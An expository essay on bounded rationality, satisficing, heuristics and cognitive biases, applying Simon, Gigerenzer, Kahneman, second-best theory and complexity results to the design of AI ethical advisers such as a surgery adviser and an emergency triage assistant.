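# Bounded rationality and cognitive biases in machine ethical decision-making

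## Background: limited reasoners, and how machines come to make ethical choices

Bounded rationality is decision-making by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. Economists and psychologists have studied it in people since the 1950s and have found many situations in which human judgement, including moral judgement, goes wrong in a predictable direction. AI systems now make some ethical choices and advise people on many more. They also work under limits and learn a lot from human judgements, so the findings about people are relevant to how engineers should build and test these systems.

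Take an adviser who answers two questions about the same patient. In one version of the story the hospital has already scheduled an operation, and someone asks whether to cancel it. The adviser says no. In the other version nobody has scheduled anything, and someone asks whether to arrange the operation. The adviser says no again. The patient's condition, the risks and the benefits are identical, yet the patient has surgery in one version and goes without it in the other. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, use this case to illustrate how a language model's advice could go wrong; it is their example, not a recorded answer. Either reply sounds sensible alone, but the pair cannot rest on the medical evidence. (In a real hospital a booking might carry information, since some surgeon presumably thought the operation wise. The example excludes this by holding the facts fixed.)

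### Maximising expected value

The textbook rule for choosing under risk is to take the option with the highest expected value. The chooser lists the outcomes that each option could lead to, gives each outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. For an option *a* with possible outcomes *s*:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*s* given *a*) × V(*s*)

Suppose the operation gives the patient a 90% chance of ten more years of life and a 10% chance of dying in surgery, while without it the patient will live exactly six more years. Counting value in years, the operation scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and no operation scores 6. Neither score depends on whether the operation is already scheduled, so an adviser who followed the rule would say "do not cancel" if it is and "arrange it" if it is not. If the chance of surviving surgery were only 50%, the operation would score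 5, and the adviser would recommend against it in both versions.

The arithmetic is easy because the example supplies all the information that is hard to get. A real adviser would need every option, including the drug treatment the example omits, every outcome and its probability, and a single scale for valuing the outcomes. In ethics, the scale may be the hardest of these to find. Counting years of life leaves out pain, the patient's own wishes and the next person who needs the operating theatre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry describes the perfectly rational agent of economic theory as one with complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the means to solve the resulting optimisation problem.

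The number of possible plans is a serious obstacle even for computers. *Resource Bounded Agents*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the philosopher John Pollock's example of a person who makes 300 decisions in a week, each with only two alternatives. That person has 2^300 possible plans, or roughly 10^90, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Faster hardware hardly helps, because a machine a billion times faster could check every plan for only about thirty more decisions in the same time.

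### Simon's alternative

Herbert Simon, an American social scientist and one of the founders of AI research, thought that economists had started from the wrong model of an agent. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he reported "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform the computations this model requires in choices of any complexity. He proposed to describe rational choice for an agent with the information and computing capacity that real organisms have, and in 1957 he named this project "bounded rationality".

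Simon replaces maximising with satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough instead of computing the best one. The agent sets a threshold, which Simon calls an aspiration level, examines options one after another, and takes the first that reaches it. In one of his examples, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. One objection is that $16,000 and $25,000 both meet this threshold, but the seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replies that offers often arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller cannot choose between the two.

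The seller still needs a way to choose the $15,000 threshold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of satisficing object that a low threshold leads people to buy the first car on the lot, and that working out a good one may take as much calculation as optimising. Simon addressed this difficulty in an appendix. The best acceptance price on any given day equals the sale price the seller can expect after refusing that day's offers and pricing optimally from then on. To compute it, the seller needs almost complete information about the probability of every future offer, which a limited agent lacks. The seller therefore starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in. More generally, aspirations rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. This process answers the charge that satisficing requires optimising, but it does not show that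 the resulting threshold will be a good one.

The paper also covers choices that involve several values, and this part matters more for ethics than the house sale does. People often pursue values that have no common measure, as when they compare jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of work, and groups must decide for members who want different things. Simon suggested setting a minimum for each value and accepting an option that meets them all. Our medical adviser could require a certain chance of survival, a tolerable level of pain and the patient's consent, without deciding how many years of life a year of pain is worth. But there may be no treatment that meets every minimum, or there may be several, and the minimums alone will not rank them.

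Simon also tried the idea on chess. A sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allows about 10^24 legal variations. Simon looked for a move that leads to a clearly won position instead of the best move, which cut the lines he had to examine to fewer than 100 in each of two test positions. This saving depends on clearly won positions making up a fair share of all won positions. The same player using the same method would do poorly in a game where winning positions were rarely easy to recognize.

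Simon later expressed this dependence by comparing rationality to a pair of scissors, a metaphor that Petracca traces through Simon's work in *A double-edged metaphor*. One blade is the mind with its limits, and the other is the structure of the environment in which the mind has to act. Nobody can explain how scissors cut by studying only one blade. Simon's successors have developed the idea in different ways and disagree about what standard a limited agent should meet.

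### Heuristics, biases and other kinds of error

Looking only for clearly won positions is a heuristic, a decision method that ignores part of the available information and does not optimise. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, add that people may use heuristics consciously or unconsciously. They reject the assumption that a shortcut must be less accurate, and treat how well a heuristic performs in an uncertain world as an empirical question. A moral heuristic is a rule of thumb for reaching a moral verdict quickly, such as "do not cause harm by acting".

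Machines as well as people use heuristics. Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell built them into one of the earliest AI programs, the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs of theorems. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that the program worked by trial and error, comparing its present state with the goal and selecting steps that reduced the difference.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement from a stated standard. In the surgery case, the standard is that the same medical facts should lead to the same treatment, and the adviser consistently departs from it towards leaving things as they are. (A preference for inaction itself is called "omission bias".) This definition doesn't require a mind, so researchers can apply it to software. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025)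 wrote 30,000 tests for 30 cognitive biases and ran them on 20 language models. Because a bias is defined against a standard, a person who disputes the standard can dispute the bias. For example, someone who believes that doing harm is worse than allowing it will not accept that every reluctance to act is a mistake.

Random error differs from bias because averaging reduces it. Suppose a hundred doctors each estimate the patient's chance of surviving the operation, which is actually 90%. If their guesses scatter evenly around 90%, individual doctors are wrong but the average is about right, and asking more doctors improves it. If the guesses cluster around 75%, the group is biased, and asking another thousand similar doctors will make everyone more confident in the wrong number without correcting it.

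In discussions of AI, "bias" usually means discrimination, as when a hiring program marks down women. The surgery adviser has a cognitive bias even if it treats men and women, rich and poor, alike. Cognitive bias and discrimination can overlap, since a stereotype may serve as a mental shortcut, but a test for one will not reliably detect the other. In what follows, "cognitive bias" never means discrimination.

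### How a machine comes to make an ethical choice

Machine ethics studies how to build machines that behave ethically. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 48 such machines, using an older division into top-down systems, which start from a theory; bottom-up systems, which learn; and hybrids of the two.

In a top-down system, a programmer writes in the principles, such as a list of duties or an instruction to maximise well-being, and the program derives a verdict for each case from them. Users can inspect the principles, which is an advantage, but it is hard to apply an abstract principle to a particular patient. The consequences of an act continue indefinitely, so whoever programs a machine to maximise well-being faces Simon's problem again and must decide where the machine stops tracing them.

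The bottom-up designer instead collects people's verdicts on a large number of cases and trains a program to predict the verdict on a new one. Nobody has to state the principle behind the verdicts, which helps because many people are surer of their judgement in a case than of any general rule. But without a stated principle, it can be hard to work out why the program reached a given answer, or to predict how it will handle a case unlike those it learned from.

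The survey appeared two years before ChatGPT. Since then a further way has become common: a person describes a situation to a general language model, built for all sorts of tasks, and asks what to do. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, started from the observation that people increasingly rely on these models to make moral decisions or advise on them. No engineer wrote a rule about cancelling surgery. The verdict comes out of several stages of training:

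- **Pretraining.** Developers adjust the model until it predicts well the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. As Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, note, a model with this objective tends to replicate the patterns of word use that recur most often.
- **Instruction tuning.** Developers continue the training on requests paired with suitable replies, so that the model answers a question and does not merely continue the text.
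- **Preference training.** Human or AI raters compare alternative answers, and developers adjust the model towards the ones that the raters prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Many models also write a chain-of-thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the final answer. Longer reasoning takes more computing time, so developers and users have to decide how much to allow for a question.

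Language models therefore don't fit clearly on either side of the older division. They learn from text and ratings that contain many human moral judgements, and a developer may also write principles for the raters to apply.

Tolmeijer and colleagues argue that a decision not to act also has a moral side, in reply to writers who would keep machines out of cases where people disagree about the right answer. Barring self-driving cars from the road, for instance, allows accidents they could prevent. Similarly, in the surgery case, an adviser that declines to answer leaves the patient's treatment to depend on the calendar.

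### Why findings about people matter to designers

Machines also have limits. A self-driving car has a fraction of a second to brake or swerve, and a language model giving medical advice has only the information about the patient that someone typed. Human shortcuts are worth studying because they help people decide under similar constraints, but human and machine limits differ. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that human short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work suggests that the number may be nearer four. A current language model can take in the text of a whole book at once. A shortcut that makes sense for someone who can keep only four items in mind may therefore be pointless for a system that can process an entire case file. Limits on computing time may also call for shortcuts that no person has ever needed.

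Machines also learn biases from the people who supply verdicts or rate answers. Random errors in these judgments average out over a large enough sample, but if most of the people favour inaction, a program that learns to predict their judgments will learn that bias too. Nothing in the data distinguishes the bias from a value that people hold.

Finally, the people who use and check these systems have biases too. A user may unknowingly pass on a bias through how they describe the situation. Maier, one of the psychologists behind the 2025 study, told PsyPost that nobody should rely uncritically on language models' advice, because the models are good at giving answers that look compelling on the surface. Review by a human expert is the usual safeguard, but the expert may share the model's bias. A hospital reviewer who also prefers not to disturb the schedule would find both "do not cancel" on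 Monday and "do not arrange" on Thursday reasonable, and approve them.

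## Three accounts of what bounded rationality asks of a moral agent

Researchers use "bounded rationality" for at least three ideas, and each leads to a different assessment of the surgery adviser, which left the schedule alone both times. Someone who thinks a limited agent should make the best use of its resources will ask whether a better answer was worth the extra computing. Someone who measures agents against an ideal will immediately call the pair of answers a mistake. Someone who judges a heuristic by its results will ask how patients fare in hospitals where advisers leave bookings alone.

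### Constraints, ideals and environments

Economists often treat bounded rationality as optimisation under constraints. The agent still looks for the best option, but counts the resources spent on information and thought as part of the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow defended this view in 2004. Simon objected strongly to it, and Gigerenzer (2010), in *Moral Satisficing*, recalls him saying that he wanted to sue people who turned his concept into another form of optimisation. Working out how much to calculate can also be harder than the original problem, which is the difficulty Simon's house seller had with the threshold.

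*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) avoids this difficulty by taking that calculation away from the agent. A resource-rational agent uses whichever heuristic its brain can run that gives the best results once the time and mental effort it takes are counted against it. Lieder and Griffiths believe that evolution and learning have already found a good heuristic for most decisions, so the agent only has to apply it. The idea comes from AI research of the late 1980s and 1990s, in which a program counts as optimal if no other program would do better on the same machine, so a limited machine can meet this standard by definition.

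On this account, an agent fails if it could have used a better method with the same time and computation. It also fails if it thinks for too long. In experiments that Lieder and Griffiths cite, people who judged whether more dots were moving left or right collected more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy required.

It is less clear whether anyone should criticise these people. Lieder (2020) redefines human rationality as making the best possible use of limited resources, but Lieder and Griffiths describe their approach as a way to model the mind and deny that it is a new standard for judging people. When people depart from a model's predictions, researchers can revise the limits it assumes. Enough revision could make almost any behaviour count as optimal, so the approach needs independent evidence of those limits.

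Daniel Kahneman, who with Amos Tversky documented many of the best-known cognitive biases, measured human judgements against those of a fully rational agent. On his account, a systematic departure from that standard is an error even if the person had no time to do better. According to Gigerenzer, Kahneman thinks that optimisation is possible and that people fall back on second-best shortcuts. Gigerenzer is an opponent of Kahneman's, however, and Kahneman seldom replied to him. In *Kahneman's optimistic view of the mind*, Collins found only one substantive remark about Gigerenzer in Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and it is in the notes.

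In ethics, people may dispute the ideal itself, and psychology cannot settle the dispute. Sunstein grants in *Is Deontology a Heuristic?* that research on how people reach moral judgements cannot show that a theory which forbids killing one patient to save five is wrong. People disagree less about a weaker ideal, such as giving the same advice on the same medical facts.

Gigerenzer judges a heuristic by its ecological rationality, meaning how well it succeeds in the environment where people use it, so a heuristic fails when it doesn't fit that environment. The rule "leave bookings alone" may serve patients well in a hospital where surgeons book operations carefully, but it would serve them badly where a clerk fills the slots at random. He thinks consistency matters only when it serves a purpose, as in checking a mathematical proof.

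### Gigerenzer's five propositions

*Moral Satisficing* applies this ecological view to ethics in five propositions:

1. People mostly satisfice in moral matters and rarely maximise. They can maximise only in "small worlds", where they know every option, consequence and probability, and most moral decisions arise in "large worlds", where surprises happen.
2. Satisficing can produce better results than maximising.
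3. The heuristics behind moral behaviour are usually general social ones, such as "do what the majority of your peers do", and not special moral rules.
4. Moral behaviour depends on the mind and the environment together, so one heuristic can lead to a good act in one place and a bad act in another.
5. People who want to improve moral behaviour may do better by changing environments than by trying to change beliefs or character.

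Gigerenzer uses "satisficing" to mean any heuristic, not only taking the first option that is good enough. He offers the propositions as a description of how people behave and as advice on reaching goals they already have. In an earlier chapter, *Moral Intuition = Fast and Frugal Heuristics?* (2008), he wrote that heuristics "are not normative ideals".

He illustrates the first proposition with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that even a small chance that God exists makes belief the better bet, because the possible reward is so large. But nobody knows the probabilities and values the calculation requires, so believers and atheists can each pick numbers that give the answer they want.

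For the third, Gigerenzer points to choices about electricity and car insurance. In the German town of Schönau, where green electricity was the default, almost everyone kept it, although nearly half the citizens had strongly opposed its introduction. In towns where the default was ordinary electricity, only about 1% chose green. Drivers do the same with insurance, which few people regard as a moral matter. In Pennsylvania, where the default was an expensive policy with an unrestricted right to sue, 79% bought it. In New Jersey, where the default was a cheaper policy, only 30% bought the expensive one. Because people tend to keep the default in both moral and nonmoral choices, Gigerenzer avoids the phrase "moral heuristic".

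The main evidence for the second proposition comes from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of finding the best mix of investments from their average returns and the way those returns move together. But he divided his own retirement savings equally among the available funds. In later studies this rule, 1/N, outperformed Markowitz's method on several financial measures, even though the method was given ten years of stock data. With 50 funds, Markowitz's method would need about 500 years of data to do better than 1/N.

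The explanation is that the optimiser has to estimate a great deal. For 50 funds it needs 50 average returns and 1,275 figures for how the returns vary, alone and together, while 1/N estimates nothing. Leaving aside noise that no method can remove, statisticians divide the expected error of an estimate into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias here is the average error, as with the doctors whose guesses clustered around 75%, and variance is the scatter from one sample of data to the next. To take some invented numbers, suppose the ideal share for one of two funds is 60%. An equal split always gives 50%, so its bias is 10 points, its variance is zero and its squared error is 100. An optimiser fitted to only a few years of prices might have zero bias but scatter around 60% with a standard deviation of 20 points, which gives an average squared error of 400. Variance is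 inversely proportional to the amount of data, so the optimiser would match the equal split's error with four times as much data and have a lower error with more.

Anyone who tries to maximise moral value also has to estimate probabilities and values from limited experience, so a simple rule might work better than calculation in ethics too. The investment studies don't show which rule, though. An investor can compare 1/N with other strategies using decades of prices, but there is no comparable record of all the good and harm that followed from keeping or breaking promises.

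Equal division can even produce inequality, as when parents divide their time equally among their children every day. Suppose they have three children, born three years apart, who each live at home for 18 years. If the parents have one unit of time to give each year, the eldest and the youngest each receive 8.5 units over their childhoods, and the middle child receives 7, because only the middle child never has the parents alone. With two children, the totals are equal.

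### Organ donation and the power of defaults

Gigerenzer's best-known evidence for the last two propositions is Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's 2003 comparison of organ donor registers. In Germany, where people are potential donors only if they opt in, about 12% had done so, compared with about 28% in the United States. In France and Austria, where people are potential donors unless they opt out, 99.9% of the population were potential donors.

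Generosity is unlikely to explain why the share of potential organ donors is eight times as high in France as in Germany. Ignorance is not a good explanation either. The Netherlands, an opt-in country, sent 12 million letters about donation to a population of 16 million. The letters had practically no effect, although only 16% of Dutch people in a survey said they were unwilling to donate. Gigerenzer thinks most people in all these countries follow the same heuristic: "If there is a default, do nothing about it."

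An online experiment by Johnson and Goldstein removed the differences between countries by asking Americans to imagine that they had just moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their donor status. More than 80% ended up as donors when donation was the default, and about half as many when the default was not to donate. When there was no default, a large majority chose to donate. Changing the default took no effort in this experiment, so laziness cannot be the whole explanation.

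Gigerenzer concludes that governments could save thousands of lives a year by choosing better defaults. The registration figures exaggerate the likely gain, because registering a donor does not always lead to a transplant. He also cites an estimate by Alberto Abadie and Sebastien Gay that actual donation rates are 25–30% higher on average in opt-out countries, after allowing for other influences such as fatal road accidents. That would be a large benefit, but it is far smaller than the gap between registration rates of 12% and 99.9%. Defaults may also register people against their wishes. In Sweden, 81% of people said in a survey that they would donate an organ, and about 86% were potential donors.

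### Should a limited agent approximate the ideal?

If an agent can't meet an ideal, the natural suggestion is that it should get as close as it can. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this suggestion for the ideal of consistent beliefs. A person with only 140 independent beliefs would have about 10^42 combinations to check for contradictions, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. But an adult who checks some beliefs seems more rational than a child who checks hardly any, so it seems that people should check as many as they can.

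Gigerenzer objects to this reasoning with a theorem from economics, the theory of the second best. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, traces it to a 1956 article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. Suppose the best outcome requires several conditions to hold at once, but one cannot be met. Meeting the others is then no longer generally best, and meeting more of them can make things worse.

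Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, gives an example with three goods, none of which would ideally be taxed. Suppose the government cannot remove a 10% tax on the first good. Abolishing a tax on the second good then lowers welfare if that tax is below 9.6%. The 10% tax pushes shoppers away from the first good, and a tax on the second reduces the imbalance between the two. The best tax on the second good is about 4.6%. If the tax on the first good is 100%, abolishing any tax of up to 61% on the second good lowers welfare.

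Gigerenzer infers that maximisation cannot be a sound gold standard in large worlds, which is a stronger conclusion than the theorem supports. Lipsey can say that abolishing the tax makes things worse only because he measures welfare the same way throughout, and 4.6% is the best rate by that measure. High welfare remains the aim. The theorem refutes the assumption that an agent gets closer to the best outcome each time it meets one more of the ideal's conditions.

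The same thing can happen in a moral calculation. Suppose an operation carries a 10% chance of a complication that would shorten the patient's life by 10 years, so the expected loss is one year. An adviser puts the chance at 20% and the loss at 5 years, and arrives at one year by luck. If an engineer corrects only the probability, the estimate falls to half a year and the advice gets worse. Correcting both errors would make the adviser more reliable. A partial correction can therefore backfire even if the ideal is sound.

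The theorem doesn't support ignoring the ideal's conditions either. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that governments with too little information to find the second-best policy should still meet the ideal conditions one at a time. Lipsey replies that Ng's own assumptions favour keeping the status quo, whatever it is, and that more realistic assumptions favour no general policy. The effect of each change depends on the case, so each case needs investigating. Gigerenzer's practice of testing heuristics in particular environments fits this result better than his conclusion about the gold standard does.

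*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* applies the theorem to moral principles themselves. A society that cannot honour one principle might then do better to depart from others as well, but it would still need a standard for deciding which departures were improvements.

### A criterion of rightness need not be a decision procedure

Long before Gigerenzer's paper, moral philosophers had distinguished the standard that makes an act right from the method people use to choose. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, was answering critics who said nobody could live by the theory that an act is right if no alternative would have better consequences. They argued that a bystander who stops to compare the consequences of rescuing or not rescuing a drowning man has in effect decided to let him drown. They added that calculating is itself an act, so a consistent utilitarian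 would first have to calculate whether to calculate, and so on without end.

Bales replied that the critics had confused a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. Someone can accept that consequences make acts right without agreeing to estimate them before every choice. He compares this to physics. A person in a burning building who starts calculating whether a jump would be fatal will die in the fire, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are useless.

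People can still use the criterion to test rules of thumb. On Bales's view, "Keep your promises" is a good rule if accepting it leads people to perform more acts that are right by the criterion. Philosophers call this position indirect utilitarianism, and Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, associates it with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton.

This reply weakens Gigerenzer's case against maximising as an ideal. When he reports that 1/N outperforms the optimiser, he compares their financial results, so financial success is the criterion and 1/N is the better procedure for achieving it. A utilitarian can accept everything he reports about the investment studies.

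But the separation creates its own problems. Bales admitted that he did not know how to tell in every case which act would have the best consequences. If nobody can tell, it is also hard to know which rules of thumb pass the test. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, adds that it can be problematic to recommend deciding by rules if those rules play no part in the criterion of rightness. A person might follow the recommended rule against lying and still act wrongly according to the same theory. Rule consequentialists avoid this by judging acts by rules, and rules by their consequences.

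### Bounded ethicality

The accounts so far judge the agent by an outside standard. In 2005, Dolly Chugh, Max Bazerman and Mahzarin Banaji introduced the term "bounded ethicality", modeled on Simon's "bounded rationality", and judged people's conduct by their own values instead. They claimed that ordinary mental processes lead people to act against those values without noticing.

Their main concern was conflicts of interest. Most people see themselves as moral, competent and deserving, so they find it hard to recognise when self-interest has influenced a decision. A doctor who receives a fee for every patient she enrols in a drug trial may sincerely believe that she recommends the trial on medical grounds alone. Warning her against corruption will not help much, because she isn't aware of any temptation to resist.

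This is a version of the ideal-norm approach, but it avoids the dispute over whose ethics should supply the norm. It requires good evidence of what people value and what they fail to notice. In Denmark, for example, 69% of survey respondents said they would donate an organ, but only about 4% of people had signed up as potential donors. Many Danes may have known that they had not signed up, so the gap alone does not show that they failed to notice something.

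A study of American teenagers who publicly pledged to abstain from sex before marriage provides somewhat better evidence. They were just as likely to have premarital sex as teenagers who had made no pledge, and less likely to use contraception when they did. Gigerenzer suggests that they were imitating their peers without realising it, and so had not prepared for breaking their word. His explanation fits Chugh and her colleagues' claim, although some of the teenagers may have foreseen what would happen and avoided buying contraceptives because doing so would have meant admitting it.

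A designer can look for the same gap in a machine by comparing a program's stated principles with its choices, without having to decide whether the program can notice anything.

### What each account would have a designer build

Consider a triage assistant, a program that decides the order in which an emergency department treats patients. The assistant has incomplete information, and patients may deteriorate while it collects more.

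A designer who accepts resource rationality would start with a measure of harm, a list of the methods that the hospital's computers can run and an estimate of the harm caused by delay. The best method is the one with the best results after subtracting the harm from delay. It would probably spend more time on some patients than on others. One question is enough to send someone who isn't breathing straight to a doctor, while a patient with vague chest pain may need twenty. *Robots are not ethical like people* (Mabaso, 2020) proposes an "optimally-bounded" artificial moral agent on broadly these lines, with a robot teacher as the example, and combines the idea with a theory in which agents become moral by following admirable people.

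If the designer instead measured departures from an ideal, they would start with the ideal ranking. Experienced doctors could rank past patients with full records and no time pressure, and the designer could look for systematic differences between their rankings and the assistant's. The assistant might, for example, rank confused elderly patients too low. The second-best theorem implies that correcting one such error does not necessarily help, since it may have been offsetting another, so the designer would have to repeat the whole test after every change. Bounded ethicality suggests also checking the assistant against the hospital's stated values. If the hospital's policy is to rank patients by need alone, the assistant should not move people up the queue because they complain loudly.

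Gigerenzer's approach would lead a designer to test several short rules on the hospital's own records and keep the one that works best there, even if it ignores most of the data. The rule would need another trial before a rural clinic adopted it, because the clinic's patients and waiting times are different. The designer would also change the hospital's procedures. If patients keep their place in the queue until a nurse reassesses them, a deteriorating patient is left waiting when the nurse is too busy to intervene. Scheduling a reassessment every thirty minutes unless someone cancels it would make a nurse's inaction much less dangerous.

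None of these designers can derive a measure of success from an account of bounded rationality. Saving the most lives, saving the most years of life and treating the sickest first can put patients in three different orders. Bales pointed out that the assistant need not calculate by the chosen criterion for each patient. The designer still needs a criterion to score the results.

Even if the designers agreed on a measure, they could disagree about which faults to repair. Suppose the assistant sometimes ranks the same patient differently depending on the order in which a nurse types the symptoms, and that fixing this would slow every decision enough to do more harm than the fault does. The resource-rational designer would leave it alone. A designer who measures departures from an ideal would still record it as an error, however much harm the repair would do. One who follows Gigerenzer would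 ask whether consistency serves a purpose in this hospital. It may well, since a patient who waited three extra hours because of typing order would have a valid complaint even if average survival were good.

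## Moral reasoning under a computing budget

All three designers of the triage assistant must work with the computers the hospital owns. Faster machines are unlikely to make their disagreement pointless if the assistant has to compare whole plans, because the number of plans grows as quickly as it did in Pollock's example of 300 yes-or-no decisions.

### Why faster machines do not solve the problem

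In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) studies how the computation needed to follow an ethical theory grows with the size of the problem. Suppose a machine judges acts by their consequences and can query an oracle that instantly reports how much good any plan would do. The machine needs *n* queries to find the best single act out of *n*, but 2^*n* − 1 to find the best combination, because each act can be in or out of the plan and the empty plan does not count.

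Order often matters too, as when a doctor must choose whether to give a drug before or after surgery. When order counts, four acts allow 64 plans instead of 15, and twenty acts allow about 6.6 × 10^18. A computer that checked a billion plans a second would need about 210 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster could check all the plans for twenty-two acts in that time, but not for twenty-three.

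Choosing the best plan is hard when acts affect one another. If the value of a plan were the sum of the values of its acts, the machine could check each act once and keep every one that does some good. But two drugs that each help a patient may be dangerous together, and a machine that checked them one at a time would prescribe both. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Comparing every combination of acts takes exponential time, so it does not meet this standard.

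Real machines also lack the oracle, so they have to predict consequences themselves. Computing exact probabilities in a large network of causes is intractable in general, and so is guaranteeing a good approximation. Stenseke also describes the restless bandit problem, using the example of a kindergarten with more children than babysitters. Unwatched children get into mischief, so the manager has to keep deciding whom to watch next. The triage assistant faces a similar problem because patients get better or worse while the nurses are busy with someone else. No method can guarantee the best schedule, or even one close to it, for every such problem in a reasonable time unless some widely held conjectures in computer science are false.

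Stenseke's conclusion that perfect moral machines are impossible is right if a perfect machine must quickly find the best answer to any problem. But the results describe the worst case. A nurse with four possible acts has only 64 plans to compare, and causal networks with few connections are often easy to work with. Somebody would have to measure how well a machine does on a particular hospital's problems.

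### Are rules cheaper than consequences?

If comparing consequences takes too long, a designer might give the machine rules instead. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended machine ethics from judging single acts to judging whole plans. According to Stenseke, their later work found that a computer can check a plan against a list of forbidden acts or goals in linear time, so doubling the problem's size roughly doubles the time. Checking whether a plan is permissible by utilitarian standards is "PSPACE-complete", meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory. Nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. Checking a plan against principles about avoiding harm is between these two in difficulty.

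Anyone can check whether a plan contains a lie by reading the plan, but to find out whether it does the most good, they also need to know what the other plans would do.

The quick check works only if somebody has already sorted acts into permitted and forbidden. "Do not harm others" is fairly manageable for a self-driving car, where it mostly means "do not hit anyone". A robot in a classroom could harm a child in many ways, and a programmer would have to foresee them or give the robot a way to recognise them.

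The Golden Rule, "treat others as you would like others to treat you", shows that information can be scarcer than computing power. A machine that uses only its own preferences has very little to compute, but a judge who reasoned this way could never send anyone to prison, because the judge would not want to go there. If the machine used everyone else's preferences instead, two possible acts and five preferences per person would require 80 billion comparisons for eight billion people. A modern computer can easily make that many comparisons, but nobody has a list of what eight billion people prefer.

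Stenseke argues that the common view of rule-based ethics as computationally simpler is false in many cases. A fast rule is worth trusting if somebody has compared it with the alternatives, and that comparison may have taken years. Otherwise, the user is relying on what Stenseke calls "optimistic conservatism", the hope that a rule has lasted for a good reason. A year spent testing a rule may still be worthwhile if a machine then applies it a million times.

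Stenseke also proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis", which holds in part that a theory meant to guide action should not require its followers to solve problems they can't. Utilitarians can reply, as Bales did, that their theory states what makes an act right without prescribing how to choose. They still need a method that a limited agent can carry out, and some evidence that it does well by their own criterion.

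### Breadth against depth

An agent that can't consider everything has to leave something out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, offer a model of what it should leave out. They represent a moral situation as a network. Each point is a person or another being that matters morally, and a link joins two of them if the state of one can affect the other. An action changes the state of some points, and the effects spread along the links one step at a time. At each step *t*, a welfare function *U* gives the whole network a score. The value of an action is the sum of these scores, with later steps counting for less:

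M\* = Σ γ^*t* × U(state at step *t*), for *t* = 0, 1, 2 and so on without end

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, each step counts for 90% as much as the one before.

An agent with unlimited computing power would choose the action with the highest M\*. A limited agent can save computation by grouping several beings together, but it must then treat them all alike. The breadth of its picture, *b*, is the number of groups plus the number of links. The agent can also stop following consequences after a certain number of steps, called its depth, *H*. Its regret is the M\* of the best action minus the M\* of the action it chose. Kanwal and her co-authors define moral progress as lower average regret on the same computing budget.

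They then put a price on breadth and depth:

αb + βbH^p ≤ B

An agent with breadth *b* that looks *H* steps ahead uses α*b* of its computing budget *B* to represent the network and β*bH^p* to follow consequences through it. The exponent *p*, which is at least 1, determines how steeply the second amount grows as the agent looks further ahead. If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 100, the limit is *b* × (1 + *H*) ≤ 100. An agent with a breadth of 10 can then look 9 steps ahead, and one with a breadth of 25 can look only 3 steps ahead. With a breadth of 100, it can represent everyone's present state but can't follow any consequences. Doubling the budget would let the agent with a breadth of 25 look 7 steps ahead.

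These figures overstate how far ahead the agent can look, because the formula counts the computation needed to follow one course of action but not to compare many. Kanwal and colleagues leave out the comparison on purpose, to isolate the trade-off between breadth and depth, and they note that the number of alternatives may grow more slowly when effects stay local. But if the agent makes one yes-or-no choice at every step, it has 2^*H* sequences to compare. Multiplying the computation by 2^*H* reduces the depth from 9 to 2 for a breadth of 10, and from 3 to 1 for a breadth of 25.

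### A moderator who looks two steps ahead

Kanwal and colleagues illustrate the model with a social network of five people, made up of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who knows all the others. The extremists start with a polarisation score of 1, the connector with 0.6 and the moderates with 0. Polarisation spreads between people who are linked. A moderator can sanction anyone at the start, which immediately lowers that person's score to 0.2 and cuts their influence on others to a tenth. Sanctions also cause resentment, which raises the person's polarisation at every later step and fades by only 5% a step.

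The welfare function subtracts points for polarisation and for disagreement between people who are linked, so every score is negative and the one closest to zero is best:

| Steps considered | Sanction nobody | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

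A moderator who looks 2 steps ahead sanctions the connector as well as the extremists, while one who looks 10 steps ahead leaves the connector alone, which is also the best choice with no limit on lookahead. Sanctioning the connector makes the long-run outcome about 0.32 worse.

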